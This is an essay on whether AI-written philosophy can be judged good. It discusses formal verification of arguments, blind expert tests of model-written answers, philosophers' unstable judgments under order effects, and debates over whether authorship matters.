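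Clay seems aware that quality is the hard part. He asks philosophers to help decide what the system should aim for and when its philosophy counts as successful. Weinberg, who introduced Clay's post on Daily Nous, has a more basic doubt about whether philosophy mainly consists of producing answers. He also worries about what the technology might replace, though he thinks it would be philosophically important if it came close to working.

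### Which parts of philosophy suit this method?

Strohmaier expects AI to drive much philosophical research partly because questions in one area of philosophy often depend on answers in others. A question in metaphysics may depend on the theory of meaning, or on physics. AI agents could find relevant claims in distant debates, formalise large numbers of published theories and use software to look for counterexamples. Clumsy prose wouldn't matter for this work. More computing power would allow more attempts, which is why he thinks philosophy will become expensive. Pensatura fits that prediction, since it already uses about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and Clay expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027.

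Strohmaier largely accepts the objection that this only works where software can verify the results. He says the most promising areas include decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, which studies what exists by deriving theorems from stated axioms. For the rest of philosophy, he replies that AI can explore thousands of options and different ways of combining philosophers' judgments to work out which combinations of views are coherent.

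I think the first half of his case is strong, but even the formal areas contain questions that software can't settle. A standard theorem in decision theory shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Lean can check the theorem's proof. But many people make choices that violate one of the axioms, and some stand by those choices after hearing the theorem. Philosophers have to decide whether these people are irrational or the axiom is wrong.

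Counterexamples also come in two kinds. Nitpick can show that a conclusion doesn't follow by describing a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and anyone can check that situation. Philosophers looking for a counterexample to a definition of "game" need a case that people would recognise as a game. Experts rejected most of the cases that Claude Opus 4.5 proposed in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, so producing cases faster would help only if someone could sort them.

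Strohmaier's reply about combinations of views is modest. Software could show that a utilitarian who accepts one principle has to give up another. This would be valuable because philosophers often disagree about a premise without knowing everything that denying it would commit them to. But several sets of views could each be consistent, as the sceptic's and Moore's are, and someone would still have to choose between them.

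Formalising theories in large numbers looks feasible. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models formalised the main result of a new paper in financial mathematics in three weeks, writing more than 100,000 lines for Isabelle. Traytel (2026) says in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* that he mostly just told the models to formalise the paper and encouraged them to keep going. He had chosen a subject he knew little about so that he wouldn't be tempted to check on them every hour, and he says he can't discuss the mathematics himself. A philosopher could get a theory formalised in the same way, but would still need someone to check the translation.

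Philosophers have started to use models like this. Claude helped Benzmüller with the formal proofs for his reply to Odifreddi and Gomes, and he says that he checked everything himself. Of the 170 statements in the files, Isabelle's kernel proved 125, and the other 45 rely on Nitpick's searches. A reader with the right software can recheck them all in about 15 seconds, but has to read the paper to decide which interpretation of "positive properties" is right.

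### How much published philosophy could a computer check?

Nobody appears to have counted how many philosophy papers contain arguments that someone could formalise. Strohmaier says only that AI projects of this kind are still the exception in philosophy. Researchers could get a rough figure by taking 200 recent articles at random and asking two philosophers to write each main argument as numbered premises and a conclusion. If both produced much the same valid argument, it would count as checkable. If their versions differed, the article would have a problem at the stage of translating its prose into a formal argument.

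They should also look at what each article's critics objected to. If most critics deny a premise and few say that the conclusion doesn't follow, formalising the arguments would rarely change anyone's mind, even if a computer could check many of them. I suspect they would find this, since philosophers are trained to spot invalid arguments and usually repair their own before publishing. But even Gödel, a great logician, proposed axioms that contradicted one another, and no one noticed for more than 40 years, until a program detected the contradiction.

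## What matching the experts shows when experts disagree about quality

Since a computer can check only a small part of philosophy, most opinions about AI-written philosophy depend on what experts think when they read it. When a model does well with expert readers, people often reason roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers couldn't tell the machine's texts from human ones, or gave the machine's higher marks.
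2. The test measured how good the texts were.
3. Philosophers' verdicts are a reliable guide to quality.

Therefore the machine's philosophy is as good as human philosophy.

In their paper on the Dennett experiment, Schwitzgebel and colleagues wrote that if experts' failure to tell texts apart counts as a measure of quality, the quality of the model's answers was "often very high indeed". They stated this assumption openly, so readers can decide whether to accept it.

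Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that the machine's texts in the test were as good as the human texts they were compared with. The conclusion is about the machine's philosophy in general, so it also requires those texts to be typical of what the machine writes.

### Finding no difference and showing that there isn't one

The Dennett experts were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, so the first premise is false for them. It fits the 98 Prolific participants better. They averaged 1.20 correct answers out of five, compared with 1.00 expected from guessing. A group of guessers would average at least 0.20 above or below 1.00 about 9% of the time, so the researchers found no significant difference from chance.

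But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true averages that fits the data reasonably well, ran from 0.97 to 1.44. At the top of that range, participants would get 29% of the questions right. By the know-or-guess calculation, they would recognise the philosopher's answer about 11% of the time. So the result is compatible with either no ability or a weak ability to tell the answers apart.

The Prolific participants even beat the experts on one question, whether a robot could have beliefs. 38% of them picked Dennett's answer, compared with 20% of the experts. Most of the participants had never heard of Dennett, so his early writings on chess computers couldn't mislead them.

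To show that two things are equal, researchers have to decide what difference would be too small to matter and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The Prolific participants rated how much each answer sounded like a real philosopher on a five-point scale, giving Dennett's answers 3.11 and the model's 3.08. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.10 points in the model's favour to 0.17 in Dennett's. If the researchers had said in advance that a fifth of a point wouldn't matter, they could have called the two equal on this scale.

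A small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose five philosophers each compare one human essay with one machine essay, and each has an 80% chance of spotting the machine. If they were only guessing, at least four would be right about 19% of the time, so a researcher who wants less than a 5% risk of mistaking guesses for skill needs all five to be right. These philosophers will all be right only about a third of the time. Otherwise the researcher will report no significant difference, even though each philosopher can usually tell the essays apart.

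Higher marks for the machine don't raise this problem, but they can also be due to chance. GPT-4.5 scored higher than the professors in 2025 in a comparison that included only 11 human answers.

### Resemblance, merit and rare ideas

In the Dennett test, people judged who had written each answer, so the scores reflect quality only when quality helps identify the author. One of the model's answers called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The experts rated it 1.2 out of 5 for sounding like Dennett, tied for the lowest rating of any answer. The Prolific participants rated it 3.59 for sounding like a philosopher, well above their average for Dennett's own answers. The answer gave no reason to think that consciousness is a force, but neither group had to judge its quality.

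Experts can also mistake a flawed answer for Dennett's. Eight of the 25 chose a reply about robots in which the model denied that chess computers have some wonderful extra kind of internal representation that people lack, though nobody had suggested that they do. Schwitzgebel and colleagues call this an error that few humans would make.

Blind grading avoids this problem because graders judge merit directly. But an average over short answers is still a poor measure of the work that philosophers value most. In 1967 Philippa Foot introduced the case of a runaway tram in a paper about abortion, to help explain when doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philosophers have argued about versions of the case ever since. Suppose that one piece of human philosophy in a thousand changes a debate like this. A sample of 11 would have about a 1% chance of including one. A machine that always wrote solid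 answers but never had an idea like Foot's could easily beat the human average in such a test, while a usually dull machine that occasionally had such an idea would probably lose.

Interviews with 21 professional philosophers at American universities, reported in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024), suggest what else the tests leave out. The philosophers said that their ideas usually start from a puzzle or tension that bothers them, and that a good idea makes progress on it. They valued precise language because a change of wording that looks trivial to others can alter a claim's meaning. They also wanted conversations and texts to offer definite, well-defended perspectives.

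The models of the time, such as GPT-4, did badly by these standards. Interviewees called them "boring", "bland" and "cowardly", and complained that the models tried to see all sides and that users could easily talk them into contradictions. None of the 21 thought the models could reliably help with the substantive parts of their work. Newer models may well do better. Ye and colleagues were also asking how philosophers think and what tools might help them, so the answers aren't grading criteria.

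Still, a grader can check only some of these qualities in a single page. The grader can tell whether the writing is precise and takes a definite position, but not whether the writer would give up that position at the first objection. Other philosophers may need years to find out whether an idea makes progress on a puzzle.

### How much do philosophers agree?

The third premise is about the judges. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers for their views on 100 questions, and how far they agreed depended heavily on the question. These are the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

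| Question | Most popular answer | Main rival | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you enter a machine that gives you a lifetime of pleasant illusions? | No, 76.9% | Yes, 13.3% | 9.7% |
| Should you switch a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one? | Yes, 63.4% | No, 13.3% | 23.4% |
| Should you push a man off a footbridge if this will save five people on the track below? | No, 56.0% | Yes, 22.0% | 22.0% |
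| If a teletransporter destroys your body and makes a copy from new matter, do you survive? | No, 40.1% | Yes, 35.2% | 24.8% |

Most respondents didn't give the right answer to the teletransporter question, whichever answer that is. If graders marked essays on this question by their conclusions, their marks would be a nearly worthless guide to the truth. Graders try to mark the argument instead, and the raters who scored single critiques in Cooper and colleagues' study showed that people with opposite views can sometimes agree on an argument's strength.

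But the two are hard to separate completely, because judging an argument includes judging whether its premises are plausible. If an essay on personal identity started by assuming that people survive teletransportation, about 40% of the survey's respondents would reject that assumption.

### Do philosophers' verdicts depend on the order of the cases?

Disagreement between philosophers would matter less if each of them gave consistent verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by showing philosophers and other people moral cases in different orders. Order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as it changed other people's. It also affected whether philosophers later endorsed general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect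 of saving them.

Defenders of philosophers' judgment had long argued that experiments on the public did not show that experts' judgment was unreliable. Ordinary people's bad intuitions about infinity, for example, give no reason to distrust mathematicians. The new results seemed to undermine this argument, which is called the expertise defence. Rini replied in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the results were puzzling. Philosophers have taught the trolley cases for years, so when someone asks about them again, they should report the opinion they already hold. Rini argues that if the order of the cases affected some philosophers, they were probably giving fleeting or unstable reactions, rather than the confident and stable considered judgments on which philosophers try to build theories.

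Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. A philosopher could be as easily swayed as anyone else, but know which of her reactions to discard. By Rini's count, order affected only 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethics specialists when they decided whether to endorse the doctrine of double effect. She admits this is limited comfort, because philosophers can't tell by introspection whether they are in the affected group. Buckwalter, who had co-written one of the studies she criticised, objected in *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"* that she had given no evidence for her empirical assumptions.

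A larger experiment tested some of her suggestions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two cases. In one, someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people to one. In the other, someone pushes or drops a person in front of the boxcar to save the five. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating if they read the switch case first, and 56% did if they read it second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

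The participants also had to choose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Although philosophers pride themselves on noticing how wording changes a claim, 79% of them chose the gamble when the first description they saw was about deaths, compared with only 32% when it was about people saved.

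Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions or expertise on these issues were no less affected.

One result from 2012 didn't reappear. In the earlier study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order of cases and 46% after the other. This time the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The conditions differed, and too few participants repeated the original ones to show whether the earlier result holds. So order clearly affected philosophers' verdicts on cases, but its effect on the principles they accept is much less certain.

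In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) reported results slightly more encouraging for the defence. They tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and members of the public. In one case, Carl can save five swimmers by diverting a shark, which will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that diverting it would result in the swimmers being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording had a significant effect on the public but not on the philosophers.

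The evidence for this advantage is shaky. In a discussion below the post, Wiegmann conceded that the public's result would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, though he would bet that it holds up. Across all five cases, the effect was smaller for philosophers, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant. Horvath and Wiegmann think that philosophers can hope for a piecemeal defence at most, in which experiments identify the particular biases that philosophers resist.

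### Why poor judges produce ties

Philosophers may be better at marking essays than at giving verdicts on trolley cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. A grader whose intuitions about trolley cases are unstable might still be excellent at noticing that an author has ignored an objection.

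Critics of philosophical expertise also point out that experts beat beginners mainly in fields that give them direct feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a long-term political forecaster gets much less useful feedback. *Why the Empirical Study of Non-philosophical Expertise Does not Undermine the Status* (*Erkenntnis*) defends philosophers against this argument. Colleagues will quickly tell philosophers that a conclusion doesn't follow, but philosophers get much less feedback on whether a paper they admired deserved their admiration.

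If philosophers are unreliable judges, this affects the two halves of the first premise differently. Suppose a human essay is better than a machine's, and careful judges would prefer it 90% of the time. If half the judges are tired and choose at random, the figure falls to 70%. If all of them choose at random, it falls to 50%, and the essays will appear equally good. Random judging therefore makes a tie more likely, whatever the quality of the essays.

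Random errors are a much worse explanation of a consistent preference for the machine's essays. A critic would have to point to a bias that many judges share, such as a weakness for fluent prose. Order effects can create such a bias if every judge reads the machine's essay second, but researchers can prevent this by varying the order.

### Three views of what makes philosophy good

Suppose a large, well-designed test finds that experts give human and machine essays the same average marks. The meaning of this result depends partly on what makes one essay better than another. Philosophers are divided about similar questions. In the 2020 survey, 43.5% favoured the view that aesthetic value is objective, and 40.6% the view that it is subjective.

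Perhaps good philosophy is whatever experts approve of, as correct spelling is whatever competent writers accept. Then the third premise is true by definition, and nobody could object that experts who approved of the machine's essays had missed a flaw that mattered. But we would still learn very little from a recognition test, because picking out Dennett's answer isn't the same as approving of it.

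Order effects are a problem for the simplest version of this view. Suppose a grader would give an essay 75 if she read it first but 68 if she read it after a brilliant one. If her approval is all there is to the essay's quality, then reading the brilliant one first makes this essay worse. A defender could say that quality is the approval experts would give if they knew the subject well and had plenty of time, whatever order they read in. That is more plausible, but the marks she gives in an afternoon are then only estimates of that approval, and equal marks no longer guarantee equal quality.

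On another view, some essays are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them, and experts detect the difference imperfectly. Equal marks are then evidence of equal quality, and the evidence is stronger when the judges are better. Suppose you initially think a model's essays are equally likely to be as good as human ones or clearly worse. If they are as good, any jury will find no difference 90% of the time. If they are worse, a good jury will still find no difference 20% of the time, and a poor jury 70% of the time. A finding of no difference should then raise your confidence that the essays are equally good from 50% to about 82% if the jury is good, but only to about 56% if it is poor.

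Mathematicians can find out which kind of jury they have by formalising proofs that referees accepted and counting how many are wrong. Philosophers have no comparable way to check whether a premise is plausible or an idea important, so nobody can be very confident which of the two calculations applies to a jury of philosophers.

There may also be no single standard for experts to detect. Some of the philosophers Ye and colleagues interviewed described progress as understanding part of the world better, others as finding new ways to think about a problem, and others as bringing hidden assumptions into the open. An essay can do one of these very well and do nothing for the others. If nothing determines how much each counts, the question of whether a machine's essays are as good as human ones has no answer until someone says what the essays should be good at.

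### A tie in which every judge saw a difference

Twenty judges mark two essays out of ten. Text A is careful and unsurprising, and text B has a striking new idea and some loose reasoning. Ten of the judges care most about rigour, and the other ten about originality:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges who prize rigour | 8 | 5 |
| Ten judges who prize originality | 5 | 8 |
| Average of all twenty | 6.5 | 6.5 |

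Every judge saw a three-point difference between A and B. If a person wrote A and a machine wrote B, a report of this test might still say that philosophers rated the machine's essay as highly as the human's. It might add that half the judges preferred each essay, which is the split expected from coin tosses.

The tie also depends on which judges the organisers invited. With 12 judges who prize rigour and 8 who prize originality, text A would win by 6.8 to 6.2, even if the essays were the same and every judge applied their own standards correctly.

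Researchers can tell this kind of tie from one in which the judges saw no difference. They could publish each judge's marks as well as the averages, and ask the judges to mark the essays again a few months later. Judges who had been guessing would reverse their preference about half the time, while these twenty would mostly repeat theirs.

If quality is just expert approval, each essay is better by the standards of half the experts, and there may be nothing more to say about which is better. If experts detect an independent quality, one group may be giving too much weight to rigour or originality, but we can't tell which group from a tied vote. If there is no shared standard, the average of 6.5 has no clear meaning because it mixes marks for two different things.

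Some comparisons hold even without an agreed standard. If an essay is both more rigorous and more original than its rival, all twenty judges should prefer it, however they weigh the two qualities. GPT-4.5's lead on all six criteria in 2025 is therefore more interesting than its lead in the overall average, because no weighting of the six could have put it behind. This assumes that the six averages are reliable and don't hide disagreements about individual criteria. It also assumes that the list includes everything that matters, which some of the graders came to doubt.

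### If the verdicts are too weak for machines

A defender of AI-written philosophy can accept all these doubts and reply that they apply equally to human philosophy. Experts decide which papers to publish, which books to teach and whom to hire, and no instrument checks their decisions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments did not involve AI, so if philosophers' verdicts are unstable, their verdicts on one another's work are unstable too. Anyone who considers expert verdicts too weak to show that an AI's philosophy is good should therefore consider them too weak to show that Philippa Foot's is.

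Blind grading makes this reply stronger. Suppose someone accepts the graders' marks as evidence that the human essays are good, but dismisses the marks for the AI essays after learning which ones they are. That looks like the prejudice that blind grading is meant to prevent.

One response is to accept the consequence and trust the verdicts in neither case. This is consistent, but few philosophers would be happy with it. In the 2020 survey, only 3.8% said philosophy makes no progress, while 46.6% said it makes a little and 41.7% said it makes a lot. The response does reveal a limit of the parity argument, though. Someone who doubts the verdicts can accept the argument's claim that if they are good enough for human work, they are good enough for a machine's, and still doubt that either kind of work is good.

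A more appealing response is that the best human philosophy has passed many more tests than one round of marking. For decades, philosophers have attacked Foot's case, changed its details and used it in other debates. An idea that survives this deserves more trust than a paragraph that a few graders liked once, which is a good reason not to treat a model that wins a blind test as the equal of the great philosophers. But the average human paper gets only a couple of referees and few readers, so it has passed much the same test as a machine's essay with the same blind marks. The machine's best idea could also come to deserve as much trust as Foot's if other philosophers spent decades on it.

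The most serious response is that experts may judge human work well without being good judges of a machine's. A clear structure and an easy command of the literature, like elegance in a proof, may be better signs of careful thought when the author is human. Suppose 80% of human essays with these signs are good, but only 50% of a machine's are. A grader who relies on the signs will give both groups the same marks, and will be wrong about the machine's essays two and a half times as often. Trusting the marks for the human essays more would then not be a double standard.

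However, the 80% and 50% are invented, and the response works only if a gap like this exists. Mathematics offers some evidence for one, since models have written wrong proofs as polished as a textbook's. The bad critiques that resembled standard objections and fooled model judges are further evidence. But philosophers have now read a great deal of AI-written text, and many have presumably learned to distrust its polish. A critic who relies on this response should be able to produce AI-written answers that expert graders admired and point out flaws that those graders would admit they had missed.

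## Whether it matters who wrote the text

A critic who trusts polished writing less when a machine produced it is treating the author's identity as evidence. Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped run the Dennett experiment, defended doing this in a July 2026 blog post that Daily Nous quotes at length. He was explaining why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and why he thinks journals should reject AI-written papers.

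### Authorship as evidence

Schwitzgebel agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. A reader with unlimited time and expertise could judge every argument directly and ignore its author. Real readers need some evidence of a text's quality before they have finished checking it, because they have to decide which papers to open and how far to trust an author on details outside their own specialty. Publication in a demanding journal is one kind of evidence, and he thinks expert authorship is another.

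He adds that this holds "even if the text is exactly the same". People reason this way about medicines. If a pharmacist hands you a tablet and you find one that looks identical on the pavement, it is sensible to swallow only the first, because you can't see whether their contents match. A chemist who had analysed both and found them the same would have no reason to prefer either. Authorship likewise matters less as a reader checks more of an argument, but philosophical arguments are hard to check completely.

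An author might say that a model wrote the draft but that they read it carefully and agree with every word. Schwitzgebel considers this weaker evidence than writing the text. Someone writing from scratch has to look for the right word, while someone reading a draft can easily let a roughly suitable one stand. Experts also respond to considerations they couldn't list, so they can't check a draft for them. For example, a philosopher who thinks that a man's upbringing helps to explain his crime might accept a sentence saying that it "accounts for" the crime, without noticing that this suggests a complete explanation. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to every use of models in writing.

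One reader in the Daily Nous discussion had given Claude a half-written paper to continue. When a passage was hard to follow, the reader had no confidence that it made sense or was worth working through. The reader had nearly always assumed that hard passages by human authors would be worth the effort, and few people would get through Kant without that assumption.

The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives a further reason to care about the author. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, and others can ask them what they meant or which alternatives they rejected. A philosopher who signs a model's paper could still provide much of this by defending the paper under questioning. STOC hopes its authors' videos will show roughly whether they can do the same.

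Still, showing that an AI wrote a text doesn't show that the text contains a mistake. When Kaufman's criticism of AI enthusiasts appeared on the blog Leiter Reports, one reader ran another's long comment through the detector Pangram, which classified all of it as AI-generated. The commenter replied that even a correct classification wouldn't show that any sentence was false or any inference failed. He was right, but Schwitzgebel's argument is about whether to spend time on a text, and the detector's result could reasonably affect that decision.

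### Why a checked proof is different

Mathematicians also use reputation to decide which claimed proofs deserve their time. In a discussion of Schwitzgebel's argument, Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading. Kris Rhodes replied that the relevant question was whether to read it when a computer merely claimed to have a proof, and that the answer was "still a hard no". He added that people could check a real proof formally, so the choice of words wouldn't have to matter.

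A few months later Alpöge published the AI-written Lean proof, and people rushed to check it. They could set aside their doubts about its author because a reader's initial opinion of the author matters less when the check is stronger. Suppose only one in a thousand AI-written proofs of famous conjectures is correct. If a checker accepts every correct proof and one in a million incorrect ones, a proof that passes has about a 99.9% chance of being correct. If a referee accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of incorrect ones, acceptance raises the chance only from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

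Authorship can still help mathematicians decide what to read. Kenny Easwaran reported a conversation with someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI, who had generated about 1,000 papers in a few weeks. Several dozen contained apparently correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but he thought only about ten papers were worth reading. These are one person's estimates, reported second-hand, but if they are roughly right, a reader who knew only that a paper came from this batch and had a correct proof would have good reason not to read it.

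### When the evidence changes

Schwitzgebel's argument relies on the claim that "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs." One commenter found this a little self-satisfied, and even Rhodes expected that in a few years a model's claim to have proved a famous conjecture might be worth checking. If 30% of experts' papers are worth reading carefully and only 5% of a model's are, knowing who wrote a paper is very useful for deciding whether to read it. If the model's share rises to 30%, authorship alone no longer helps with that decision, and if it rises further, readers should start with the model's papers. Schwitzgebel can accept this because his claim is about present models, but an editor who wants a permanent ban needs another reason.

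Patrick Lin offered a reason for ignoring AI-assisted texts that depends less on their quality. People using AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them, so he thinks busy philosophers can reasonably ignore such texts. This would save them time even if the texts were as good as human ones. But they would also miss good arguments, and they could save the same amount of time by reading a random selection of all texts.

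Other commenters thought that authorship matters much less once a paper is published. Dale Miller said that a human author is a useful sign when he finds an unpublished paper online, but matters much less if the journal *Ethics* has published it. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that papers vary greatly even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought harder about the topic than the referees have.

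Both could be right, depending on how good the referees are. Under the same invented rates, 30% of the experts' papers and 5% of the model's are worth reading. If a journal is four times as likely to accept a paper worth reading as one that isn't, 63% of the experts' accepted papers and 17% of the model's would be worth reading. If each paper had to pass two independent rounds of such review, the figures would be 87% and 46%. Stricter review makes authorship matter less, but review would have to be very reliable to make authorship irrelevant.

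### Blind review

A rule that only people may submit papers is compatible with blind review, at least if journals can enforce it. Journals hide authors' names so that referees won't rely on reputation, and a more awkward objection for philosophers is that this seems wasteful if authorship is such good evidence. But under the rule, referees would know only that a person wrote the paper, not which person, so an unknown student and David Chalmers would get the same credit for being human.

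Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's choice of words, but doubts that journals can prove a model wrote a text. Editors can prove plagiarism by finding the source, but a model's text has no such source. Journals would have to rely on authors' promises and on editors' and referees' hunches, which would favour authors who are already trusted and those who know what a particular group thinks human writing sounds like. Braham shared a test of spotting AI-written hotel reviews, on which his colleagues scored between 53% and 66%. Another reader, who scored 75%, pointed out that hotel reviews are short and formulaic, so philosophers might do better with papers in their own field.

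Detection software could help with enforcement, but it might also threaten anonymity. In the preprint that Weinberg discussed, the models that could tell human from AI writing could often also name the human. The private reviews in that test came from only six people, so the results may not apply to thousands of referees. A journal could also have the software report only whether a person wrote the paper. One commenter on Weinberg's post wasn't very worried, because blind review in philosophy already depends partly on referees' honour. Many authors present their papers at conferences or post drafts online, and a referee who wanted a name could usually find it.

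### Philosophy as something people do

In August 2026 Kaufman argued that authorship matters in itself, not only as a clue to quality, because where philosophical ideas come from and how someone expresses them are crucial to philosophy. He complained that colleagues who embrace AI treat research as accumulating "important truths", so that only the result matters. He thinks philosophers will never accumulate such truths, because they have disagreed about every significant question for millennia and keep reviving supposedly refuted theories. In his view philosophy is much more like literature than science, and philosophers can hope only that their distinctive voices and perspectives will last. He also thinks arguing with other people is an essential part of the work, and objects to philosophers who have two dozen colleagues but would rather sit alone with Claude.

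Kaufman was responding partly to a comparison he had seen repeatedly, that no one would care how a cure for cancer was discovered so long as it worked. That is probably true, but for two reasons that may not apply to philosophy. Doctors can test the cure by giving it to some patients and not to others, without knowing anything about its inventor. Patients also want to get well, and a drug can cure them even if they don't understand it. Lin made the first point on Daily Nous, objecting that philosophers usually have no agreed way to verify an answer. Even if they had one, the second difference would remain. If a perfectly reliable machine printed "You have free will," people would learn something important, but many would still want to know why.

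P. D. Magnus makes a similar point in the APA's *Offloading to AI Means Not Doing Philosophy* (2026). He cites John Stuart Mill's warning that people who remember true claims without knowing what justifies them may be left with only empty words. Magnus often starts a paper with a conclusion in mind and finds, as he spells out the argument, that he no longer believes it. If he asked a model to fill in the argument instead, he might publish the conclusion and go on believing it.

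This is a good reason for Magnus to write his own papers, but it gives his readers less reason to care whether he did. If an explanation is clear, they can come to understand why its conclusion follows whether Magnus or a model wrote it.

### The replies to Kaufman

The philosopher David Wallace thought a selection effect had misled Kaufman. Philosophers used to argue about whether matter consists of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. Such questions mostly moved out of philosophy into specialised subjects once people made enough progress on them. The questions still in philosophy are the ones nobody has settled, so the field looks as if it never settles anything.

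Wallace then asked what makes Dennett's book on free will, *Elbow Room*, valuable. If its value lies mostly in the process by which Dennett came to write it, AI can't do philosophy. If its value lies mostly in its effect on readers, who usually never met Dennett, the question is whether AI can write something as good. Wallace said AI definitely can't yet, and guessed that it wouldn't any time soon.

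A reader named Mitchell-Yellin replied that a work can be valuable to its author for one reason and to its readers for another. An author may refuse to use AI because it would spoil what she gets from writing, while a reader may not mind how she wrote the paper, and the two needn't disagree. This distinction removes much of the conflict between Kaufman and his critics, though Kaufman would probably say that readers also value the voice of a particular person.

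Another reader offered Kaufman a dilemma. Even if philosophers never agree on whether consequentialism is true, they can discover smaller truths, such as that one view has an unexpected consequence or is incompatible with another. If such truths exist, a fast and capable AI should help find them. If they don't, philosophy seems to be a game like chess or sudoku.

The first half is persuasive, and Kaufman later said he had denied only that philosophy makes the kind of progress many of his colleagues have in mind. The second half is too hasty. Solving a sudoku rarely changes how people act, but someone who works out what she owes her ageing parents may treat them differently afterwards, even if other philosophers would never accept her answer.

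Seth Lazar takes a milder position than Kaufman. In *New*, a post about a conference and book series that Lazar is launching, Weinberg (2026) quotes him as saying that the series treats progress as "more than just the accumulation of true claims", which leaves room for true claims to matter. Lazar considers the annual conference especially important now that AI can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper". The same page links to a reply of sorts by Daniel Greco, who says that if people lose something significant when AI makes a discovery before they do, they seem to have gained something significant too.

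### The case for ignoring the author

Daniel Kodsi, the editor of The Philosophers' Magazine, thinks people should ask whether writing is true, useful, illuminating or worth reading before they ask who wrote it. He regards AI as one more support for writers, like an editor or a dictionary. In his view, academic writing exists to circulate claims and arguments, so "What matters is the research, not the researcher." Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) quotes his defence and objects that good ideas would circulate anyway, through talks and emails. It argues that researchers publish mainly so that qualified peers can correct them, and that writing their own paragraphs prepares them to change one belief without giving up all the others.

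That describes well what publishing can do for a researcher who stays in the field. It doesn't show that Kodsi is wrong about the paper, because readers can still learn from a correction after the author has died or lost interest.

The answer may also depend on what a text is for. In *The text is not the product*, Herzog (2026) argues that texts are almost always a means to something else, and that part of the point of a good one is that a person stands by its words. Commenting on some of her examples, Easwaran wrote that machines can't usefully write texts meant to show mastery of a subject or to form bonds between people, but might usefully write ones meant to communicate ideas or help others solve problems. A philosophy paper can belong to both groups, since a hiring committee reads it to learn about the candidate and a stranger working on the same problem reads it for the argument.

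*Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026), published in The Philosophers' Magazine with ChatGPT 5.4 as its listed author, takes Kodsi's view further. It says that writing's basic purpose "is not to display the unaided workings of an individual mind", a phrase that also appears in Kodsi's earlier post. If the article is right, the overlap doesn't affect whether the claim is true. It also argues that nobody thinks a calculation is better because someone did it longhand. But anyone can check a calculation, so the comparison works better for proofs than for philosophy.

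### What a blind test could bear on

Schwitzgebel's argument depends on a factual claim that researchers could test. They could have experts judge papers by other experts, papers by models, and papers that models wrote and other experts approved, without knowing which were which. The judges would need much longer than Meng and colleagues' graders spent on short answers, because a hurried reader would miss the advantages he describes. If the three kinds of paper kept doing equally well, authorship would no longer be useful evidence of quality.

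A blind test could also show whether AI-supported papers meet Kodsi's proposed standard, but not that the standard is the right one, because anyone who agrees to judge the papers by their text alone has already accepted most of his view.

No such test can measure the value that Magnus finds in working out his own position. A judge who saw only completed crosswords would rate one copied from the back of the book as highly as one that someone had solved, but nobody would conclude that copying is as good as solving.

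Kaufman's view is partly testable, because he also suggests that software can't help philosophers understand things it can't feel or care about. If experts repeatedly learned as much from a model's essays on grief as from the best human ones, he would have to give up that suggestion. He could still say that the model's essays don't express anyone's experience of grief, and the experts' judgments wouldn't count against that.
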